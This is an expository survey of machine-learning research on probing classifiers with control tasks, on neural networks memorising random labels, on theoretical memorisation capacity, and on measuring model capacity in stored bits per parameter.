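A language model represents each word in a sentence as a list of numbers, which changes from layer to layer. To test whether these numbers encode the word's part of speech, for example, researchers train a probe to predict the part of speech from the numbers. A high score on new sentences could mean that the model represents parts of speech, or that the probe learned to recognise each word and give its usual tag, such as "verb" for "walk".

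Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tried to separate these explanations with a control task. They gave every distinct word one of 45 tags at random, with roughly the same tag frequencies as in the real data, and used that tag wherever the word occurred. "Walk" might always be an adjective. They then trained the same kind of probe on the random tags and defined its selectivity as

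$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}.$$

Unlike a randomised-label test, a control task can be scored on held-out sentences. Each word has the same random tag wherever it appears, so a probe that has memorised the tag for "walk" will be right about "walk" in a new sentence. If every occurrence had its own random tag, as every image has its own random label in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, accuracy on new sentences would stay at chance. The control task measures how well a probe can memorise a tag for each word, which could explain a high score on the real task.

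Hewitt and Liang used ELMo, a language model from 2018, and a standard collection of newspaper sentences. The table shows the percentage accuracy of three probes on ELMo's first layer. The linear probe has no hidden units, and the others have one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
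| 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The largest probe gained only 0.1 points on the real tags but more than 20 on the random ones, so its extra capacity mostly helped it memorise words. Cutting it to ten hidden units barely reduced its performance on the real task. Dropout, which limits a network by switching off random units during training, did not reliably improve selectivity. The large probe also often tagged names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural, apparently because it combined signs of a name with signs of a plural.

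Selectivity and accuracy can rank layers differently. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the probe may be more accurate on the first layer because it can identify words more easily there, not because that layer represents parts of speech better.

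### Objections to control tasks

Selectivity uses accuracy on random tags to measure how much of the real score memorisation could explain. This works only if memorising words would help about as much on the real task. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that a baseline is needed but argues that control tasks are too unlike language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, depending on the sentence, but a control task always gives it the same tag. The best strategy there is to memorise each word's tag and guess the most common tag for unknown words. On the real task, the same strategy gets "love" wrong whenever it takes its less common tag. A more direct check would be to compare the probe with a baseline that gives each word its most common real tag.

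The difference in difficulty is clearer in Hewitt and Liang's other task, in which the probe must find the word that each word grammatically depends on. In the control version, each distinct word is randomly assigned to always point to itself, to the first word in the sentence or to the last. A probe with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, so its selectivity was −0.7. This does not show that the network contains no grammar, because a probe could not identify the verb's subject in a new sentence by memorising one of three simple rules for each word.

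Hewitt and Liang write that only the probe itself can learn a control task, because the network can't have encoded random tags. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this. Its probe, which prompts the language model, reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This gave it the worst selectivity in the comparison, contradicting the paper's other results. The paper argues that if the probe alone were responsible for the control score, it should be able to learn the task from any representation.

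Hewitt and Liang's figures support the objection. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags with ELMo's first layer, 65.2% with the second and 75.7% with an untrained version of the network. Control accuracy therefore depends on both the probe's capacity and how easily the probe can identify words from the representation. Hewitt and Liang use this dependence when they compare layers, and their conclusion compares probes to craftspeople, whose results depend partly on their materials. Low selectivity does not by itself show that the probe is too powerful.

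*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes replacing accuracy with the number of bits needed to describe the labels given the representations. This measure reflects the effort of learning the task as well as the final score. The paper reuses Hewitt and Liang's data and a large probe with low selectivity, and reports that the measure works without the tuning that selective probes require.

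### Random-label controls in recent studies

Researchers still use the original design. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns a random part of speech to each distinct word and relabels the training, validation and test data accordingly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research for AI safety, presents selectivity as a baseline for probes in general and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the probed property. This inference is too strong, because a control based on words can only rule out memorising words. For example, a probe for whether a statement is true could score well by detecting a confident tone, and random tags for words would not reveal this.

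A control should therefore preserve any shortcut the researcher suspects. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) does this with two open language models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. The researchers took internal states from the models' step-by-step reasoning and patched them into other runs, which sometimes recovered the result. They trained probes to predict from a state whether patching it would work. States from early in the reasoning worked more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by recognising a state's position.

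One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, equivalent to a random tag for each word, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the position. The other control shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves the success rate at every position and removes any other link between states and labels. Chaibub Neto and colleagues similarly kept each man's recordings together when they shuffled diagnoses. The control probes use the penalties chosen for the real probes.

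The study measures selectivity as a difference in AUC. Selectivity against the shuffled labels was positive for all 50 probes, averaging 0.284 for LLaMA and 0.263 for Qwen. These are not 50 independent confirmations, because the probes cover different tasks and layers of just two models. But position can't easily explain differences this large, because the control probes had the same positional information.

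## Models with more parameters than training examples

A linear regression with as many coefficients as training examples fits any targets exactly. Image-recognition networks usually have far more parameters than training examples, but training searches for the parameter values gradually and could easily miss those that fit random labels. In 2016 Zhang and colleagues trained networks in the ordinary way on random labels, and nearly all of the networks fitted them.

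### The 2016 experiments

Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs in ten classes. Zhang and colleagues cropped each photograph to 28 by 28 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, giving 2,352 numbers. They trained small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks that slide small filters across a picture to detect the same local patterns everywhere. They also trained multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), in which every unit receives all the outputs of the previous layer and the design does not reflect the layout of a picture.

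In the main test, every training image received a label drawn at random from the ten classes. The step size and its schedule were the same as for the real labels. The results below come from training without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images).

| Network | Parameters | Parameters per image | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, real labels |
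|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 33 | 100% | 9.78% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception without batch normalisation | 1,649,402 | 33 | 100% | 10.12% | 82.00% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 28 | 99.82% | 9.86% | 76.07% |
| MLP, three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 35 | 100% | 10.48% | 52.39% |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 24 | 99.34% | 10.61% | 50.51% |

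The networks trained on random labels did no better than guessing on test images, which was inevitable because the labels had no relation to the images.

The larger experiment used ImageNet, with 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 classes, and the full-sized Inception V3 network. After training on random labels, the network reproduced 95.20% of them, or about 1.22 million. With the same training setup, it reached 99.53% on the real labels. Zhang and colleagues had not tuned the setup for random labels and expected that some tuning would close the gap.

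They also trained on CIFAR-10 with partly corrupted labels, and on three versions with altered images:

- **Shuffled pixels.** One fixed rearrangement of the pixels applies to every image.
- **Random pixels.** Each image gets its own rearrangement.
- **Gaussian noise.** Random numbers with the same mean and variance as the photographs replace every image.

When some of the training labels were corrupted, the networks still fitted the training set perfectly at every level of corruption. As corruption increased, their error on test images rose steadily towards the 90% expected from guessing. At intermediate levels, the networks memorised thousands of false labels but still classified new images better than chance.

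The random-pixel and Gaussian versions keep the real labels but destroy the structure of the images. Rearranging a photograph's pixels preserves its colours, which still give a clue to the label, since a mostly blue image is a little more likely to be a ship or an airplane than a frog. Gaussian noise removes that clue. In both versions the small Inception began to fit sooner than it did with random labels on real photographs. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because random images lie far apart, whereas two photographs of dogs resemble each other, which makes it hard for the network to label one a truck and the other a frog.

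Random labels slowed training, but not by much. *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2021), which republishes the original paper with a survey of later work, plots the time three of the networks took to fit CIFAR-10 at each level of label corruption. Fitting fully random labels took at most about four times as long as fitting the true ones.

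### What regularisation prevented

Regularisers at their usual strengths mostly did not stop the 2016 networks from memorising random labels, although they are supposed to limit a model's capacity. The table gives the networks' accuracy on randomly labelled training images with various regularisers switched on.

| Network | Data | Regulariser | Training accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
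| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | 100% |
| MLP, three hidden layers | CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | 100% |
| MLP, one hidden layer | CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | 99.21% |
| Small AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | Weight decay | Failed to converge |
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | Random cropping | 99.93% |
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | Random flips and rotations | 99.28% |
| Inception V3 | ImageNet | Weight decay | 87.81% |
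| Inception V3 | ImageNet | Weight decay and dropout | 91.18% |

Cropping, flipping and rotating make the task harder because the network gets a new version of every picture on each pass and has to fit the same arbitrary label to all the versions. For these two runs, Zhang and colleagues did change the recipe, training for longer and raising a decay factor from 0.95 to 0.999. They call it the weight decay factor, but they probably mean the number that multiplies the step size after each pass, which is 0.95 in their usual recipe. The change matters a great deal because, if the step size shrinks by 5% after every pass, all the steps of an endless training run add up to only 20 passes at the initial step size. With a factor of 0.999, they add up to 1,000.

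This makes AlexNet's failure hard to interpret. Weight decay may have prevented the network from fitting the random labels at all, or it may have slowed training so much that the step size became too small before the network could fit them. Zhang and colleagues report longer runs for Inception but not for AlexNet. They also used only each network's default weight decay, so the table doesn't show what a stronger penalty would do.

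Later experiments varied the strength of regularisation. Becker and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a network that treats a picture as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet with noise in 10% of the labels. As they increased the weight decay, the network's accuracy on the mislabelled training images fell almost to zero. Dropout and label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full confidence in each label) also reduced memorisation. So regularisation can prevent a network from fitting noise, but the amounts people ordinarily used in 2016 were usually too small.

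Some methods improve predictions on new images without reducing capacity. In *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, weight decay and label smoothing lowered the number of examples a convolutional network could fit. Sharpness-aware minimisation, which steers training towards parameter settings where small changes hardly affect the loss, did not lower it, even with random labels.

### Why 102,352 weights are enough

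Zhang and colleagues also proved that a very simple network can fit any targets at all. For *n* different inputs of *d* numbers each, it needs 2*n* + *d* weights. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise. For an input *z*, the network computes

$$c(z) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j \max(a \cdot z - b_j,\ 0).$$

The direction *a* consists of *d* weights, and there are *n* thresholds $b_j$ and *n* output weights $w_j$. The proof chooses them in that order:

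1. Pick a direction *a* that gives every input a different value $x_i = a \cdot z_i$. Each pair of inputs rules out only the directions exactly perpendicular to the difference between them. A finite number of such thin slices can't fill the whole space, so a direction picked at random will do.
2. Number the inputs in increasing order of $x_i$, and place one threshold just below each, so that $b_1 < x_1 < b_2 < x_2 < \dots < b_n < x_n$.
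3. Unit *j* now outputs 0 for every input before the *j*th and a positive number from the *j*th onwards.
4. Only unit 1 responds to the first input, so set $w_1$ to make the first target right. Units 1 and 2 respond to the second input, so set $w_2$ to correct whatever error $w_1$ leaves there. Carry on to the end. Each new weight fixes its own target without disturbing the earlier ones.

The eight seedlings with permuted heights are a small example. Each input is a single number, the seedling's age, so *a* can be 1. Each threshold can be the previous seedling's age instead of a value between the two ages, which keeps the numbers whole.

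| Weeks | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted height | 3 | 5 | 9 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 7 |
| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Output weight | 3 | −1 | 2 | −11 | 9 | 2 | −6 | 3 |

At three weeks, the first three units output 3, 2 and 1 and the rest output 0, so the prediction is 3 × 3 − 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 9, as required. The network's predictions form a zigzag line through the data points, and each output weight is the change in slope at one threshold. The network has 17 weights, but the heights determine only the eight output weights. Once the direction and thresholds are fixed, finding the output weights is a linear regression with as many predictors as targets.

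For CIFAR-10, *n* is 50,000 and *d* is 2,352. The classes can be numbered 0 to 9 as targets. The construction needs 2 × 50,000 + 2,352 = 102,352 weights, about a sixteenth of the number of parameters in the small Inception.

This count is slightly low because all 50,000 hidden units share the same *d* incoming weights. In an ordinary network each unit has its own, and Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018) note in *Small ReLU networks are powerful memorizers* that the construction then needs (*d* + 2)*n* weights, or 117.7 million for CIFAR-10. They found a smaller design with two hidden layers, each about 2√*n* units wide. For CIFAR-10, each layer has 448 units and the network needs about 1.25 million weights.

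### How few parameters could suffice

Zhang and colleagues also say, more loosely, that a two-layer network can represent any targets as soon as it has more parameters than examples. Their theorem requires more than twice as many parameters as examples, which is not far from the minimum if the targets can be any real numbers. *Approximation in shift-invariant spaces with deep ReLU neural networks* (2020) proves that a ReLU network of fixed design needs at least one parameter per target in that case, so the minimum for 50,000 targets lies between 50,000 and the theorem's 102,352.

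*On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) shows that a network can fit any class labels on *n* examples with roughly √*n* parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, if no two inputs are extremely close together. The network stores the labels in the digits of its weights, much as the sine rule stores them in its single adjustable frequency. It projects the inputs onto a line, divides them into groups, and stores each group's positions and labels in two very long numbers. A deep stack of narrow layers then reads the digits until it finds the position that matches the input, and returns the label stored with it.

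Using fewer parameters requires storing each one more precisely. With about √*n* parameters, each one needs about √*n* bits, and Vardi and colleagues prove that no network design can avoid this. The network therefore still has to store about *n* bits in total, roughly one for every two-class label. Ordinary computers give each weight a fixed number of bits, usually 32 or fewer, so the number of weights has to grow almost in proportion to the number of examples.

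The number of parameters needed also depends on how far apart the inputs are. Vardi and colleagues cite a 1997 theorem by Eduardo Sontag that a network needs at least (*n* − 1)/2 parameters to fit every labelling of every set of *n* points in general position, or about 25,000 for a set the size of CIFAR-10. The network with √*n* parameters can be smaller than this only because it doesn't have to fit inputs that almost coincide. Yang and Yang (2026), in *Memorization capacity of deep ReLU neural networks characterized by width and depth*, extend the construction to networks of many shapes. For inputs that are not too close together, the width multiplied by the depth must grow roughly as √*n*, so a deep, narrow network needs far fewer parameters than a shallow, wide one.

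All these theorems concern the worst case, which can be very different from a set of photographs. Yun and colleagues prove that a network with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU units can't fit some data set of 515 points with real-valued targets. This happens when the points lie along a line and the targets go up and down. Each unit can bend the network's output only once along a line, so 512 units can't follow more than about 512 turns. Yet the 2016 network with one layer of 512 units fitted 99.34% of 50,000 random labels. Photographs are not lined up like that, and for points in general position Yun and colleagues prove that 4*n*/*d* + 4*k* hidden units suffice for *k* classes. With the figures for CIFAR-10, this comes to 126 units. *Memorization With Neural Nets* (2023) continues this work with an analysis that goes beyond the worst case.

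Another theorem by Yun and colleagues implies that the MLP with three hidden layers of 512 units can represent any labelling of any 65,536 different images in ten classes, so it has enough capacity for CIFAR-10. None of these results establishes whether training will find the right weights. Vardi and colleagues leave that question open for networks with many fewer parameters than examples.

### How capacity grows with width

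Attri and Guth measured how wide a network must be for training to succeed. They used a network with three convolutional layers and one hidden layer, at eight widths ranging from one-sixteenth to eight times that of the basic design. They trained each version on five portions of CIFAR-10, from 3,125 images to all 50,000, and stopped when the network had fitted every label or completed 100 passes through the data.

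With random labels, the width needed grew roughly as the number of images to the power of 0.4, so twice as many images required a network about 1.3 times as wide. Most of the weights connect one layer to the next, so their number grows roughly with the square of the width, and the wider network has about 1.7 times as many. If the number of labels a network can fit were strictly proportional to its number of parameters, the power would be 0.5. The data can't really distinguish 0.4 from 0.5, since each width was double the one before and Attri and Guth ran each combination only once. In a second series of runs, with larger batches of images for the larger data sets, the power was between 0.35 and 0.48.

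Networks needed more width to fit random pixels, with powers of 0.5 to 0.7 in the first series. This conflicts with *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?*, which reports that replacing the images with Gaussian noise raised the number of examples that networks could fit. Training length may explain the difference. That study trained every network until it reached a minimum of the loss, while Attri and Guth stopped at 100 passes and describe their random-pixel runs as irregular and sometimes unstable.

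### Networks that agree only on the training images

Two networks that fit the same random labels perfectly must agree on every training image, but they can still disagree on new ones. Attri and Guth's 20 networks disagreed more and more on new images as they memorised the labels, so they can't all have been labelling new images by the same rule, such as copying the label of the most similar training image under a shared measure of similarity. Their disagreement on the training images also grew for a while before it fell.

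Attri and Guth measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when all the networks give the same probabilities and largest when they are confident of different classes. They compared it with the value expected from 20 equally confident networks that each pick a class at random. With random pixels, the disagreement on new images closely followed this value. With random labels on real photographs, it stayed below the value, and with true labels it was much lower still.

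The result for random labels doesn't quite support Attri and Guth's conclusion that networks seem not to use any inductive bias (a built-in preference for some solutions over others) when they memorise. If the networks disagree less than independent guessers would, they may share some tendency in how they treat photographs. But unequal confidence could also explain the gap, because the benchmark assumes that all the networks are equally confident. Either way, a memorising network's perfect fit to the training labels is almost no help in predicting its answers on other inputs.

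### Why larger data sets need fewer passes

If a network stored each random label separately, the number of times it had to see an image shouldn't depend on how many other images there were. One might even expect a larger set to take more passes, because the labels compete for the same parameters. Attri and Guth found the opposite. For a network four times the basic width, the number of passes needed to reach 95% training accuracy on *n* images closely followed

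$$t_{95}(n) = a + \frac{b}{n}.$$

In the first series of runs, *b* was between 72,000 and 78,000 for true labels, random labels and random pixels alike, while *a* was 10.3, 34.7 and 29.4 respectively. For random labels, this means about 59 passes with 3,125 images but only 36 with 50,000. (With true labels and 50,000 images it is about 12, so random labels took three times as long, in line with the 2016 experiments.)

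Attri and Guth take this as evidence that a network does not learn arbitrary associations independently of one another, and they leave the mechanism open. The result is less mysterious when training is measured in weight adjustments. The network adjusted its weights after every batch of 108 images, so *b*/*n* passes through *n* images amount to *b*/108 adjustments, which is about 700 for any size of data set and for all three tasks. The formula therefore describes a start-up period of about 700 adjustments, followed by a fixed number of passes. A network that starts from random weights might well need such a period before it can fit anything, and with more images it completes the period in fewer passes.

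The second series also fits this account. The batches grew in proportion to the data set, so each pass contained about 29 adjustments, and the step size grew in the same proportion. If the start-up depends on the total distance covered, it should again take fewer passes with more images. It did for random labels, with counts only slightly higher than in the first series. For random pixels, the advantage disappeared at the larger sizes, where the networks failed to memorise the whole set within 100 passes. The formula summarises these runs well, but one run per combination and five data set sizes are too few to establish it as a general law.

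### Reading a perfect fit

When a network reproduces every random label, its capacity under that training procedure is at least as large as the data set, but the result does not show how much larger. The small Inception and the three-layer MLP both had a noise fit of 1 on CIFAR-10, so the test can't rank them. One of them might have failed at 60,000 images and the other at 600,000. This saturation problem affects most tests of large networks on small data sets.

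Differences just below 100% training accuracy are hardly more informative. AlexNet's 99.82% and the one-layer MLP's 99.34% differ by 240 images out of 50,000, and a few more passes through the data might have removed the gap. On ImageNet, Inception V3 fitted more random labels with both weight decay and dropout than with weight decay alone, although dropout should make memorising harder. Differences of that size probably reflect how training went as much as they reflect capacity.

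Fitting one random labelling perfectly is also a weaker result than shattering, which requires that a network be able to fit every possible labelling. Zhang and colleagues describe their networks as able to shatter the training data, but there are $10^{50{,}000}$ ways to put 50,000 images into ten classes. A network that could fit only one labelling in a thousand would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of fitting the one drawn. Success therefore makes it very likely that the network can fit a substantial share of the labellings, but it doesn't show that the network can fit them all.

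Becker and colleagues trained networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a dataset like CIFAR-10 but with 100 classes, and used an extra output layer to predict random labels. Accuracy on the random labels rose with width until it reached 100%, and it stayed there for all wider networks.

To rank networks that saturate, an experimenter has to make the task harder until they fail. Attri and Guth narrowed the network, while *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* enlarges the data set. The paper's procedure starts by training the network on a small number of examples. If the network fits them all, the researchers train a freshly initialised copy on a larger random sample, and they repeat this until the network fails. After each failure they try three more random starting points, in case the first was unlucky. They also check that training has reached a true minimum of the loss,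 so that a network doesn't fail merely because they stopped too soon. The largest number of examples fitted is the network's effective model complexity.

Real collections of photographs are too small to measure how many randomly labelled images these networks can fit, so the researchers generated 20 million artificial images in ten classes. The networks fitted significantly fewer randomly labelled images than they had parameters, and the number grew roughly in proportion to the parameters. The 2016 experiments on CIFAR-10 could not have revealed this limit, because every network had at least 24 parameters per image and, without regularisers, fitted all or nearly all of the images. Convolutional networks fitted more randomly labelled images per parameter than MLPs or vision transformers did. Adding layers raised capacity more efficiently than widening them.

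The number of examples a network can fit still depends on the kind of label. When the researchers merged the classes of CIFAR-100 at random into fewer classes, real labels became easier to fit and random ones harder. They suggest that with few classes, random labelling forces the network to give many dissimilar images the same label, contrary to its inductive bias. A random label drawn from 100 classes also contains more information than one drawn from two, so a network that fits the same number of examples in each case has stored more information with 100 classes. Counting examples does not capture this difference, which is one reason to measure capacity in bits.

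## Measuring capacity in bits

A bit is the information in one fair coin toss. A label drawn uniformly at random from ten classes carries log₂ 10, or 3.32 bits, and one drawn from 100 classes carries 6.64 bits. Counting in bits accounts for the number of classes and also lets experimenters get around saturation. They enlarge the random data set until the amount of information in the trained model stops rising, and take the highest value as the capacity.

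### Stored bits

The measure relies on a link between prediction and compression. Suppose Anna and Ben both have the same set of photographs, but only Anna has the random labels, and she wants to send them to Ben in as few bits as possible. Without the model, she needs 3.32 bits for each ten-class label. If they both have a copy of the trained model, she can use short codes for labels to which the model assigns a high probability and longer codes for the rest. With arithmetic coding, a label with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits, plus a negligible overhead. The total is the code length of the labels under the model. The photographs contain no information about the random labels, so any bits Anna saves must come from information about the labels already stored in Ben's copy of the model.

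For *n* labels and *V* equally likely classes, the saving is

$$\text{stored bits} = \underbrace{n\log_2 V}_{\text{uniform predictor}} - \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2\frac{1}{p(y_i \mid x_i)}}_{\text{trained model}}.$$

The uniform predictor gives every class the probability 1/*V*. It is the constant predictor for this kind of data, because the best constant prediction under log loss matches the class frequencies, and evenly drawn labels have equal frequencies apart from chance. With 50,000 labels in ten classes, matching the actual frequencies instead would save about six bits out of 166,000. The number of stored bits is therefore the noise fit under log loss multiplied by the total information in the labels. A network that gives every random ten-class label a probability of one half has a noise fit of 0.70 and stores 2.32 of the 3.32 bits in each label.

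For permuted labels with unequal classes, the baseline should be the entropy of the class frequencies. If 90% of patients are healthy, for example, a model that makes the same prediction for every patient would appear to store 0.53 bits per patient under a uniform baseline.

Luck contributes almost nothing to the result. A model with no information about the labels has a chance of at most $2^{-k}$ of saving *k* bits, so the chance of saving even 20 bits by luck is about one in a million. The same inequality limits how much a model can store. If a model's parameters take up *B* bits of memory, they have at most $2^B$ possible settings. Each setting saves *k* bits on at most a fraction $2^{-k}$ of all labellings, so all the settings together do so on at most a fraction $2^{B-k}$, which is tiny when *k* is well above *B*. A model with 32-bit parameters therefore can't store appreciably more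 than 32 bits per parameter, however well it is trained.

### Why 50,000 labels are too few

Random labels for the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images carry 3.32 bits each, or about 166,000 bits in total. The small Inception that Zhang and colleagues trained fitted all of them with 1,649,402 parameters, so it demonstrated a capacity of only 0.1 bits per trainable parameter. Its true capacity could be much higher. At 3.6 bits per parameter, a figure discussed below for language models, the network could store random labels for about 1.8 million images, 36 times as many as the CIFAR-10 training set contains.

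To find the limit, the experimenter trains a fresh copy of the model on larger and larger data sets until the number of stored bits levels off. *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* uses a similar procedure but stops when the model first fails to fit every label. Below the limit, the model stores nearly everything, so the stored bits grow with the data. Beyond it, doubling the data roughly halves the fraction of the noise that the model fits, so the total stays about the same.

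### The label recorder

In *The Label Recorder Method*, Rong, Khant and colleagues applied a simpler version to classical models, most of which have few parameters. They shuffled the labels of 300 small images of the digits 0 and 1, trained each model on them, and recorded its accuracy on the same images, averaged over 500 shuffles. They repeated the test with random numbers in place of the images.

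| Model | Accuracy, digit images | Accuracy, random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes (treats each pixel separately) | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| Linear support vector machine | 0.56 | 0.59 |
| Logistic regression | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Majority vote of the 6 nearest training examples | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Decision tree, 1 yes-or-no question | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Decision tree, up to 6 questions in a row | 0.79 | 0.87 |
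| Decision tree, up to 16 questions in a row | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| AdaBoost (weighted vote of many simple trees) | 0.81 | 0.87 |

Random inputs, which lie further apart, were easier to fit. Rong and colleagues attribute the support vector machine's low score to its flat decision boundary. But logistic regression also has a flat boundary and can express the same rules, so the gap between their scores must come from how they were trained.

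To turn accuracy into a number of memorised examples, Rong and colleagues compare each model with a rote memoriser, a lookup table that holds a limited number of examples and guesses the rest. With *d* examples and ℓ equally common classes,

$$\text{memorised examples} = d\cdot\frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/\ell}{1 - 1/\ell},$$

which is the noise fit by error rate multiplied by the number of examples. For AdaBoost on the digit images, this gives 186 out of 300.

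That figure is too generous if all we have is the model's list of answers. A rote memoriser knows 186 labels for certain, while a list with an accuracy of 81% doesn't show which answers are right. Collins, Sohl-Dickstein and Sussillo (2016), in *Capacity and Trainability in Recurrent Neural Networks*, use a formula that allows for this. For *b* two-class labels and an accuracy of *p*, the information in the answers is

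$$b\,\bigl[\,1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\,\bigr],$$

or about 90 bits for AdaBoost. The stored-bits formula avoids the problem when a model gives honest probabilities, because the model can then be confident of the labels it has memorised and undecided about the others.

For most of the models, accuracy fell towards 50% as Rong and colleagues enlarged the data set to 5,000 examples. The nearest-neighbour vote stayed where it was. Each training example is its own nearest neighbour, so it has one certain vote and needs support from the other five, whose labels are random. If ties are broken by a coin toss, the vote is right with probability

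$$\frac{1 + 5 + 10 + \tfrac12\cdot 10}{32} = \frac{21}{32} \approx 0.66,$$

whatever the size of the data set. The stored bits therefore grow without limit. This is possible because the method keeps the whole training set, so its memory grows with the data, and it has no fixed number of parameters to divide by.

### Recurrent networks

Collins and colleagues measured bits per parameter in recurrent networks, which process their input over several steps and reuse the same weights at each one. Cover's theorem shows that a linear classifier can store 2 bits per weight. To find the corresponding figure for recurrent networks, the researchers trained the networks to match random strings of zeros and ones to random two-class labels. An automatic tuning program chose the training settings and the number of examples together to maximise the stored bits. It typically needed hundreds or thousands of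 complete training runs for each network design and size.

The networks stored between 3 and 6 bits per parameter, averaging about 5, and the total grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Networks restricted to ReLU units reached only about 3.5. Some designs had gates, which are extra units that control what a network keeps from one step to the next. Gated networks usually perform better in practice, but the plainest design stored slightly more. Collins and colleagues explain this by showing that the plain networks are much harder to train on difficult tasks. With less tuning, an experimenter could easily have mistaken that difficulty for low capacity.

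### Language models and random tokens

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) applied the method to GPT-style language models, which predict each token of a text (a word or a piece of one) from the tokens before it. A model can shorten the code length of ordinary text either by memorising it or by learning the language, and these are hard to separate. They therefore trained models on sequences of 64 tokens drawn uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each token carries 11 bits, and each sequence 704. No sequence helps to predict another, so any reduction in code length must come from memorisation.

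The researchers trained models of various widths and depths for a million steps and enlarged the data sets until the number of stored bits levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. For example, a model with about 7 million parameters stored about 25 million bits, the information content of 36,000 sequences. Training on the largest data sets had not converged, so the figures are lower bounds. The study covers hundreds of models with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, including models trained on real text. The later conference version, *How much can language models memorize?*, gives the same estimate.

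Numerical precision had little effect on capacity. Models with 16-bit parameters stored 3.51 bits per parameter on average, and models with 32-bit parameters stored 3.83, so doubling the memory for each parameter raised capacity by only 9%. An experiment in *Just How Flexible are Neural Networks in Practice?* also suggests that lower precision uses memory more efficiently. The experiment replaced the 32-bit parameters of an image network with four times as many 8-bit ones, and the new network fitted about one random label for every four parameters. The standard network fitted fewer labels with the same amount of memory.

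### How much a LoRA adapter can store

A capacity measurement is hardest to interpret when a model fails to fit. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (Tan, Du and Feng, 2026) reports several kinds of failure. A LoRA adapter is a small trainable addition to a frozen language model. It adds a correction to some of the model's weight matrices. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose width is the adapter's rank. For a 192-by-768 matrix, a rank-1 correction has 960 trainable numbers, compared with 147,456 numbers in the matrix itself.

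Tan and colleagues used the same kind of random sequences as Morris and colleagues. They trained their main base model, which has 2.2 million parameters, on Wikipedia articles, then attached adapters to its attention layers, its MLP layers, or both. Attention layers move information between positions in the text, and MLP layers process each position separately. The table shows the bits per trainable parameter after three lengths of training.

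| What they trained | Trainable parameters | 16,000 steps | 64,000 steps | 256,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The whole model | 2.2 million | 3.04 | 3.62 | 3.95 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 16 | 197,000 | 2.91 | 3.20 | 3.40 |
| Adapter on MLP layers, rank 5 | 38,000 | 2.61 | 2.89 | 3.06 |
| Adapter on all layers, rank 3 | 37,000 | 2.42 | 2.76 | 2.99 |
| Adapter on attention layers, rank 8 | 37,000 | 1.35 | 1.75 | 2.03 |
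| Adapter on all layers, rank 1 | 12,000 | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.39 |

The adapters stored 2.0 to 3.4 bits per parameter. The whole model stored 3.95, close to the 3.83 that Morris and colleagues found at the same precision. Storage also clearly plateaued as the number of training sequences grew. After 128,000 steps, the rank-16 adapter stored 620,000 bits with either 2,048 or 4,096 sequences, and 653,000 with 8,192. As a check, Tan and colleagues scored 1,024 random sequences that were not in the training data and found less than a quarter of a stored bit in each.

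Shorter training lowered every capacity measurement. After 16,000 steps, the values were 14% to 34% below those after 256,000, and even at 256,000 steps they were still rising by 2% to 7% with each doubling of training time. To compare training lengths fairly, Tan and colleagues copied each run shortly before each stopping point and gradually reduced the copy's step size to zero, so that every measurement came from a properly finished run.

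Placement had a large effect too. With almost the same number of parameters, the MLP adapter stored 51% more per parameter than the attention adapter. Tan and colleagues suggest that this is because an MLP adapter changes the model's internal state directly at the position of the prediction, while an attention adapter acts through averages over earlier positions. The gap was much wider on Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model (2.27 against 0.53).

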